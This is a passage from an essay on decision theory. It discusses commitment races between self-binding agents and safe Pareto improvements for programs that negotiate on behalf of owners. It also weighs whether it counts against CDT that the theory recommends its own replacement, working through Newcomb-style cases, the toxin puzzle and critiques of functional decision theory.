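He mentions two definitions from bargaining theory. The *Nash* solution picks the division with the largest product of the players' gains. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get. Suppose Ann and Bob have $100 to divide, and Bob can't use more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann about $67 and Bob about $33, two thirds of the most each could get. If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about $117, and neither can back down.

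Updateless agents are especially exposed to this. Kokotajlo observes that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and that agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible, even if their early beliefs are still nearly arbitrary. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had no way to bind himself to the resolution.

One objection is that a clever agent would see the disaster coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo answers that the agent will want to think first, but fear of committing too late will make it stop thinking too soon. Another objection is that serious threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program can do it by changing a few lines of code and can prove that it has. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against,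 or may see no need for a reputation. He isn't sure the problem is big. His case is strongest for agents that can read each other's code but can't talk before they commit, and weaker for agents that have time to negotiate.

### Slowing the race down

One remedy is for agents to agree that commitments become binding only after a waiting period, when each agent can confirm or withdraw its own after seeing what the others have announced. Ann and Bob would then learn that their demands total $117 while they could still change them. But they may compete to confirm first, so the protocol needs rules for that stage too. Both must also accept the protocol before either makes a commitment outside it.

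Another remedy is to write a program that neither gives in to an excessive demand nor always punishes it. In the number game, suppose Ann is content for Bob to have 5. If he names 8, her program gives way and names 1 with a probability of 60%, and spoils the deal the rest of the time. Bob's demand is then worth 0.6 × 8 = $4.80 to him, less than the $5 he could have had by asking for 5. For any other number *n* above 5, her program gives way with probability 4.8/*n*, so that he never gains by asking for more. Here are Ann's average payoffs:

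| Ann's program | Bob reads it, then chooses | Bob is already fixed on 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Best responder** | 1 | 1 |
| **Always punishes** | 4 | 0 |
| **Sometimes punishes** | 4 | 0.6 |

The program that sometimes punishes beats the best responder if the chance that Bob reads it first is more than about 12%. For the program that always punishes, the chance must be more than 25%. The program that sometimes punishes also does better when there is honest disagreement about what is fair. If Bob's program treats $6 as its fair share and won't take less, a program that always punishes leaves both Ann and Bob with nothing. With the one that sometimes punishes, they reach a deal 80% of the time, and Bob averages $4.80 and Ann $2.40.

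This reduces the damage but doesn't end the race. Bob could still gain by committing early to 8 against a best responder, and Ann must choose her program before she learns what he has done. Once she knows he is committed to 8, the milder program costs her 40 cents, and a CDT agent that could still rewrite itself would drop it. Barasz and colleagues leave the wider problem open. They say that in games with several reasonable outcomes, programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot turn the original game into one of bargaining or coordination but give no way to resolve it.

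### Changing a representative's instructions

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer consider *principals* who hand a game over to representatives, such as owners who send programs to negotiate for them. The owners may not know which deal the programs will reach, or whether they will reach one. But they may still be able to change the programs' instructions so that, however the negotiation would have gone, no owner ends up worse off and some may end up better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement*.

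Suppose two owners' programs are competing for the same site. Each can demand it or yield. If both demand it, they sabotage each other's machines and each owner loses 5. If only one demands it, its owner gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they share the site and each owner gets 1. The owners now agree that if both programs demand the site, the programs will shut down for a day instead of sabotaging each other's machines. Each owner then loses only 1, but each program must treat the shutdown as a loss of 5.

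| | Cost or gain under old instructions | Under new instructions | What the programs count |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −5 each | −1 each | −5 each |
| **One demands** | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| **Both yield** | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The last column matches the first, so the programs face the same choice as before and should choose the same way. If the programs would have clashed 10% of the time, each owner gains 0.4 on average. If they would never have clashed, nobody gains or loses. The owners don't have to agree on the probability of a clash or on who deserves the site.

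The false cost is essential, because a program that counted the shutdown at its true cost of 1 would have less reason to avoid a clash and might demand the site more often. So each owner does better with a representative whose utility function differs slightly from hers. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues about realistic agents doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that nobody else can react to the agent's code. When others can, an agent may achieve its own goal better by giving its successor a slightly different one.

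The method requires that the programs treat two games alike when the games differ only in the names of their outcomes. Each owner also needs to know that the other has made the same change. Otherwise, her program may shut down while its opponent sabotages it. The owners can arrange this with a conditional program like Tennenholtz's, which follows the new instructions if the other program also contains them and follows the old ones if not.

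Several safe improvements may also be available. One might replace sabotage with a shutdown in which the first owner loses 1 and the second loses 3, and another might reverse the figures. Either is better than sabotage for both owners, but they will disagree about which to adopt, and each could try to secure the one they prefer by committing first.

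## Does it count against a decision theory that it recommends its own replacement?

An owner who sends a program to negotiate for her may do better by giving it a goal slightly different from her own. Nobody would conclude from this that her own goal is mistaken. CDT and EDT agents can likewise foresee situations in which code that follows some other theory would earn them more, yet some writers take this as evidence that neither theory is a correct account of rational choice.

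### The argument from self-recommendation

Soares and Fallenstein trace the starting point for this question to Brian Skyrms, who observed in 1982 that choosing a procedure for making decisions is itself a decision problem. An agent can therefore use a theory to choose which theory to follow, and the theory is *self-recommending* if it picks itself. CDT often doesn't pick itself. They cite a 2004 paper by Simon Burgess, which points out that a CDT agent would pay for the chance to commit itself in advance. In Newcomb's problem, it would pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer before the predictor reads its code. Yudkowsky argued in *Timeless Decision Theory* that a good theory should be reflectively consistent, which rules out CDT.

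As an argument against CDT, this comes to:

1. By CDT's own calculation, the best code to install before the predictor reads it is code that takes one box.
2. An act is rational if and only if the best code to install would produce it.
3. So taking one box is rational, even after the predictor has left.
4. After the predictor has left, CDT recommends taking both boxes. So CDT is wrong about which acts are rational.

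A defender of CDT can hardly deny the first premise, so the argument depends on the second, which we can call the *code standard*. Without it, CDT doesn't contradict itself by ranking programs and acts differently, because they are different options. At 7:00 the agent chooses between programs, one of which will cause the box to be full, while at 8:00 it chooses between acts, neither of which will.

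The code standard is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify who judges the code or when. If a CDT agent judges it at 7:00, the best code is Son-of-CDT, which still takes both boxes if the predictor read the agent's code before then. The argument therefore leads from CDT to a theory that depends on an arbitrary date. Reaching LDT requires judging the code by LDT, which assumes that LDT is right.

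Recommending itself also isn't enough to make a theory good. Suppose a theory gives a program 1 point if it follows that same theory and 0 otherwise. Anyone who adopts the theory will want to keep it, as with Ring and Orseau's survival agent, but it's useless for deciding anything else. So failing to recommend itself is at most a mark against a theory.

### Agents that can't bind themselves

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that some failures of this kind don't count against a theory. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within the hour. She will have to leave Eden if she eats infinitely many. Each slice is delicious, and no single slice changes whether the total is finite or infinite. So she is better off eating each slice, whatever she does about the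 others, and she ends up eating them all and having to leave Eden.

If Eve could bind herself in advance, she would eat some large finite number and stop. Arntzenius and his colleagues therefore blame her inability to bind herself rather than the theory that recommended each bite. Their principle is that a theory isn't at fault for disasters that binding would prevent. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) shows that this principle has a surprising implication for Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent does badly there only if it had no chance to bind itself before the prediction, so under the principle the wealth of one-boxers is no evidence against CDT. The principle would also excuse theories that aren't self-recommending, since an agent that can install another theory can bind itself.

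Meacham concludes that we should reject the principle. This removes one defence of CDT, but it doesn't establish the code standard, because someone can believe that such disasters sometimes count against a theory without believing that every rational act comes from the best code.

The principle wouldn't protect CDT in every problem anyway. In Retro Blackmail, a CDT agent turns down a free chance to bind itself, so a lack of opportunity can't explain its later loss.

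### Making oneself irrational

The philosopher Derek Parfit opposed the code standard. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to hurt his children unless he opens the safe. The police are fifteen minutes away. Even if the man opens the safe, the robber may well kill the whole family to stop them from identifying him. But the man has a drug that will briefly make him thoroughly irrational. He takes it and tells the robber that he loves his children and would like them killed. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber has little reason to carry them out and a good reason to run.

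Parfit says that taking the drug is rational but that the man's behaviour under its influence is not. A theory of rationality can therefore recommend acquiring a disposition and classify the resulting acts as irrational without being false.

This seems clearly right about some of the man's acts. Begging a robber to kill one's children doesn't become sensible just because a useful drug causes it. So the code standard is too broad as it stands, but its defenders can narrow it. The family is safer because the robber sees that threats won't open the safe. If the robber could see that a sober man would never open it, that man would be just as safe without begging. The drug only makes the refusal convincing. A defender of LDT can say that refusing is rational and that the man's other acts are side effects of the only program available to him.

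Parfit would reply that a sober man who sees his child in danger should do whatever is best for the child now. The example doesn't settle the question, because people who disagree about blackmail will disagree about the sober man too.

A simpler comparison, with beliefs, explains Parfit's view well. Suppose someone pays a million dollars to anybody who sincerely believes that whales are fish, and a pill produces the belief. Taking the pill may be rational, but the belief is still false. Truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on who pays for them. CDT's defenders think that acts also have a standard of their own, namely what they cause, but their opponents deny this, so the comparison can't persuade them.

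### An intention worth a million dollars

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) separates the value of a plan from the value of carrying it out. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and the money will be in her account the next morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. She may not arrange any outside pressure on herself, such as a bet that she will drink it.

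Suppose she would pay $5,000 to avoid the illness. She gets $1,000,000 if she intends to drink, so she comes out $995,000 ahead even if she does drink. But she knows tonight that by tomorrow afternoon she will already have the money or not, and drinking will do nothing but make her ill. Kavka concludes that she can't form the intention, because she can't intend to do something she knows she will have no reason to do.

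A machine could get round this by installing a program that drinks. A program written to switch to not drinking at 1 a.m. wouldn't count as intending to drink. Installing the program shows only that the machine can make itself drink, not that drinking is rational. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, distinguishes a decision from a trigger for some mechanism that later takes control of the agent. Someone who acts on an earlier decision is still in rational control, and the decision appears to have authority over her. A machine that can't stop itself drinking needs no such authority, but a person in the afternoon does. The puzzle is whether last night's good reasons supply it.

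David Gauthier held that they do. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he had already argued that it can be rational to adopt a disposition to cooperate and then to act on it. In an essay of 1994, "Assure and Threaten", he proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test. Applied to some of the earlier cases, it gives a mixture of answers:

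| Situation | Carrying out the plan | Never having had the plan | Gauthier's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxin, money already paid** | $995,000 | $0 | Drink |
| **Transparent boxes, B is full** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Take one box |
| **Counterfactual mugging, heads** | −$10 | $0 | Don't pay |
| **Counterfactual Blackmail, virus already out** | −$150 million | −$100 million | Pay the blackmailer |

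The agent acts like an updateless agent in the first two rows and like a CDT agent in the last two. This pattern may be closer to common sense than either theory is. We admire people who keep their end of a bargain after they have received what they were promised, but few of us think that someone should pay for a coin toss that has already gone against her.

But Gauthier's rule isn't self-recommending either. Like a CDT agent, an agent that follows it would gain $100 million if, before the blackmailer reads its program, it installed code that refuses blackmail. So anyone who rejects CDT by the code standard must also reject Gauthier's rule.

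Bermúdez (2010) identifies a difficulty for all such views: an agent has to act from a different perspective than the one from which sticking to the plan seems right. At midnight the woman can see that a person who drinks will be richer, but in the afternoon, with the money in the bank, that fact no longer favours either option.

### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

CDT's defenders have a standard answer to the taunt "if you're so rational, why aren't you rich?" Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) said that if someone good at predicting behaviour rewards irrationality, irrational people will do well. David Lewis agreed, arguing that two-boxers are poorer because the predictor never offered them the million, and that they made the best of what she did offer.

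Imagine 1,000 agents of each kind, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

| | Found box B full | Found box B empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-boxers** | 990 agents, $1,000,000 each | 10 agents, $0 each | $990,000 |
| **Two-boxers** | 10 agents, $1,001,000 each | 990 agents, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

Two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers who found the same thing in the box, but across all agents, one-boxers get $979,000 more on average. Both comparisons are correct, so we can't use the figures to decide which one measures rationality.

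CDT's defenders can reject the reply that Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is fair because only the agent's policy matters. As Schwarz (2018) points out in *On Functional Decision Theory*, they can define a fair problem as one in which the payoff depends only on things the agent controls at the time, and the contents of the box aren't among them. If "depends" instead means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz finds no neutral sense of "fair" in which FDT always does best.

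But the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality isn't neutral either, because she rewards one-boxing, which is irrational only if CDT is right. She puts the million in the box for any program that will take one box, whatever its reasons, including a CDT agent that one-boxes because it thinks it may be a simulation. A CDT defender can consistently make the charge, but it can't be evidence for CDT.

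The "why ain'cha rich?" argument doesn't help EDT's defenders much. If ending up poorer refutes CDT in the ordinary Newcomb problem, it also refutes EDT in the transparent version, where EDT agents take both boxes too.

### Judging acts and judging programs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill traces much of the dispute to a failure to say whether a decision theory evaluates acts, characters, rules or programs. Moral philosophers make the same distinction. A utilitarian may think that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and also that people should follow rules such as "almost never lie", because those who try to calculate every time do less good.

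MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as looking for the best procedure to run and judging acts by whether they fit it. CDT and EDT judge acts directly, so on this reading their theory isn't a rival to either. MacAskill proposes *Global CDT*, which applies causal reasoning separately to everything, including acts and the sort of person to be. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where others can tell what sort of person one is, the right act may be to defect even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

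This is a coherent way to reject the code standard. An irrational act can result from a rational disposition, and the theory needs no repair. But it is awkward as advice, because Global CDT recommends that an agent become a one-boxer and then take both boxes, and no program can follow both recommendations. A programmer has to follow the verdict about code and ignore the one about acts. Global CDT also shares the limits of Son-of-CDT, so it stops recommending that an agent become a cooperator once someone has copied the agent.

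Demski answers that FDT also evaluates something definite, namely the algorithm's output for a given input. This is narrower than a whole program, and it avoids MacAskill's complaint that the best program for a real brain or computer would be a collection of rough shortcuts, not FDT, CDT or EDT. But it also means that FDT isn't simply a theory of the best code to install, and some objections to FDT depend on the difference between evaluating outputs and evaluating code.

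### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, though *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*. His first objection uses a case of blackmail. Someone has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer demands $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and nothing like this will happen again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane", since the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

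A commenter on the essay, James, objects that FDT would pay if the demand were small enough and the blackmailer fallible enough. Schwarz replies that he needs only one case in which it wouldn't. Both are right, as a calculation shows. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and that the blackmailer misjudges people with probability *e*, threatening only those he expects to pay:

```
Policy of paying:    (1 − e) × $1
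Policy of refusing:  e × $100,000
```

The policies of paying and refusing break even when *e* is about 1 in 100,000. FDT recommends paying if *e* is one in a thousand, since refusing would then cost $100 on average, and refusing if *e* is one in a million, when the average cost is only 10 cents.

In the second case, the agent expects to save 90 cents by being a refuser, but the unlucky one in a million loses everything. Schwarz judges the act from the unlucky agent's position. dxu replies that the person facing the demand may be only a hypothetical version of the victim, and that this version's refusal keeps the real victim from being blackmailed. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. That seems a fair reply to dxu's wording, but it doesn't change the difference between the two policies.

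Schwarz would give agents different goals and keep CDT. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would refuse blackmail, and blackmailers would leave him alone. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy cared equally about both scores, mutual cooperation would count as 4, a single defection as 3 and mutual defection as 2. Cooperating would then be better whatever the copy did. James complains that this proposal gives up the distinction between goals and strategies. It also doesn't avoid replacement, because a selfish CDT agent that turns itself into a proud or generous one keeps its decision theory but replaces its utility function.

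### A father who followed the same theory

In another of Schwarz's cases, *Procreation*, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born. So FDT recommends having them. If he follows that advice, he will be miserable, while a CDT agent in his place would have a good life.

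Suppose a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 60 and no life 0. If *q* is the probability that he wouldn't exist had FDT recommended against children, FDT values not having them at 100(1 − *q*), so it recommends having them when *q* is above 40%.

Several readers reject the example. One argues that if every ancestor needed the same reason to have children, the family would never have started. James argues that the father's choice couldn't have been the same, because his own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answers that he assumed only that the son has *reason to believe* the choices were the same, and that a critic should apply FDT to the case in detail. A third reader calls the comparison unfair because it gives the CDT agent better options than the FDT agent.

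These replies show that the story must be stated carefully, but I think it makes an important point about code. An engineer who could rewrite the son's program today would make him childless and happy, since the father has already had his son. So the best code to install now would not follow FDT. FDT considers everything its output settles, which includes the father's choice as well as the effects of the son's own program. Someone who accepts FDT's verdict here can't be relying on the code standard alone, unless they apply it to code installed in the whole family before the father chose.

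### A bomb in the box

MacAskill's main objection uses two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and the agent will burn to death if they take it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted the agent would take Right. She left a note saying she predicted Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

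FDT recommends Left because an agent with a policy of taking Left loses nothing unless the predictor errs, while one with a policy of taking Right nearly always loses $100. Left has the lower expected loss unless death is as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. But the agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill argues that FDT therefore violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome.

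Demski replies that someone who takes Left is like a gambler who accepts a bet at very good odds and loses. The loss doesn't show that the bet was foolish. He adds that anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents come to be in it, and should then judge agents by how they do over the whole process. Over the whole process in this problem, agents who take Left almost never see a bomb.

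But the gambler can't take back his bet after he sees the dice, whereas the agent in front of the boxes can still take Right. Demski's argument shows that taking Left is part of the better policy. To conclude that taking Left is the rational act, Demski needs the code standard or something close to it.

Gauthier's test supports MacAskill's position here, because an agent that carries out the plan to take Left burns to death, whereas without the plan it would have lost $100.

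A commenter points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, an updateless agent can adopt the policy "take Left if it's empty, otherwise take Right". The predictor will forecast Left, so the agent will usually pay nothing, and if the predictor errs, the agent will lose only $100. So the objection works only if the simulation also saw a bomb. In that case the agent can't be sure it isn't the simulation. But if it cares only about itself, it will take Right anyway, just as a selfish agent that may be simulated takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The commenter thinks updateless theories can't represent this kind of selfishness. That may be a serious problem for a theory of human choice, but it may matter less for a machine whose designers can choose its goals.

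Another commenter observes that even a selfish person would commit to Left before opening her eyes. The first commenter replies that she made no such commitment, so it is rational for her to take Right. They agree on all the payoffs and disagree only about the code standard.

MacAskill's other objections concern which predictions FDT counts. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that a predictor goes only by nationality. She isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes, although the prediction is as good as any other. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for wanting FDT, and it does for anyone who wanted it because they felt that one-boxing is right wherever prediction is possible. But installing new code wouldn't change a prediction based on nationality, so the best code to install also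 takes both boxes. People who adopted FDT because of the code standard should therefore be content with FDT's answer.

MacAskill also argues that there isn't always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator prints a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign's meaning is also reversed there, and different things if it isn't. FDT's advice could then depend on how one interprets the predictor's notation. Demski concedes that this is a big challenge, but suggests that logical counterfactuals might depend partly on the agent's own beliefs, as many statisticians think probabilities do. He also thinks that CDT will need a similar account if the physical world is ultimately mathematical, though defenders of CDT needn't grant that.

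### Two choices, each sensible, with a bad total

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed tries to show that CDT fails by its defenders' own standard. Those defenders say that a one-boxer knowingly leaves $1,000 behind. Ahmed describes a pair of choices, called *Newcomb Insurance*, in which CDT agents knowingly leave money behind too. Schwarz examines the case in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021).

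The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting "accurate" wins $25 or loses $75. Betting "inaccurate" wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

| | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| **One box, bet "accurate"** | $125 | −$75 |
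| **One box, bet "inaccurate"** | $75 | $75 |
| **Both boxes, bet "accurate"** | $25 | $25 |
| **Both boxes, bet "inaccurate"** | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that trusts the predictor will later bet "accurate". Knowing this, a CDT agent that expects the predictor to have predicted one-boxing takes one box and gets $125 in total. But whatever the prediction was, it would have been $50 richer if it had taken both boxes and bet "inaccurate". If it expects a prediction of two-boxing and takes both boxes, it gets $25, and would have been $50 richer with the option in the second row. Ahmed concludes that if leaving money behind is no objection to CDT here, it was no objection to one-boxing either.

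Schwarz answers that an agent controls only its present choice, and that its future self is like another player. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would do better if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone, so neither is irrational for failing to. Similarly, the agent can't choose the last row when all it can choose now is how many boxes to take.

This defence is consistent, but it has a surprising result for an agent that *can* choose a whole program. Suppose the agent chooses both acts at once, after the prediction. If it leans towards the last row, it infers that the predictor foresaw this, so the second row looks better, but once it leans towards the second row, the last row looks better again. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* discusses a case with the same pattern, Gibbard and Harper's story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Whichever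 city the man plans to be in tomorrow, he expects Death to be waiting there, so the other city looks safer.

In Schwarz's analysis, an agent choosing a program is stable only when it is undecided, which is worth $75. An agent choosing one step at a time can settle on taking one box and betting "accurate", which is worth $125. So under Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, an agent does $50 worse when it can choose its code for both steps. An EDT agent picks the first row either way.

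Schwarz accepts the mismatch between planning and acting. He says that an agent that doesn't control both steps misrepresents its situation if it plans as though it did. But an agent that can rewrite itself does control both, and for that agent the lower figure is right. Ahmed's puzzle therefore casts doubt on the idea that a CDT agent can only gain from being able to choose its own code, but it doesn't refute CDT's account of single acts.

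### What the code standard is needed for

Many of the claims in this dispute don't depend on the code standard at all:

| Claim | Does it need the code standard? |
|---|---|
| **A CDT agent will rewrite itself before a predictor reads its code** | No, only CDT's own calculation |
| **A designer who expects such predictors should install something other than CDT** | No, only the payoffs of the programs |
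| **One-boxing is rational after the predictor has left** | Yes, unless another argument supports it |
| **CDT is false because it recommends its own replacement** | Yes |

Soares and Fallenstein are mainly concerned with the second claim. Schwarz and MacAskill could accept it for many environments and still reject the last two claims.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer one reason to accept the standard itself, which is that followers of every theory would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They argue that it would be strange if parents should hide the correct theory from their children. MacAskill replies that what parents should hope for depends on the world their daughter lives in. If people burn followers of FDT at the stake, a parent will hope that she follows something else. Restricting the argument to fair problems excludes this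 case. But Parfit would accept the rest of the argument and say that parents should sometimes hope for irrational children.

Consistency over time supports counting self-replacement against a theory, without relying on Newcomb's problem. If an agent's goals stay the same and it learns nothing unexpected, it seems odd for it to reject at 8:00 what it rightly planned at 7:00. However, consistency alone doesn't determine which of the two judgements should change. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, an agent who won't drink the toxin tomorrow, and so doesn't intend to tonight, is also consistent, but she misses the prize for intending to drink it.

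LDT's defenders can also do without the code standard, because they have a direct argument about acts: two exact copies can't make different moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This argument is as strong after the copying as before. Self-recommendation can't be used against CDT after the copying, because a CDT agent that has already been copied *does* recommend itself and turns down the program that cooperates. If CDT is wrong in that case, the mistake must be in how it evaluates acts.
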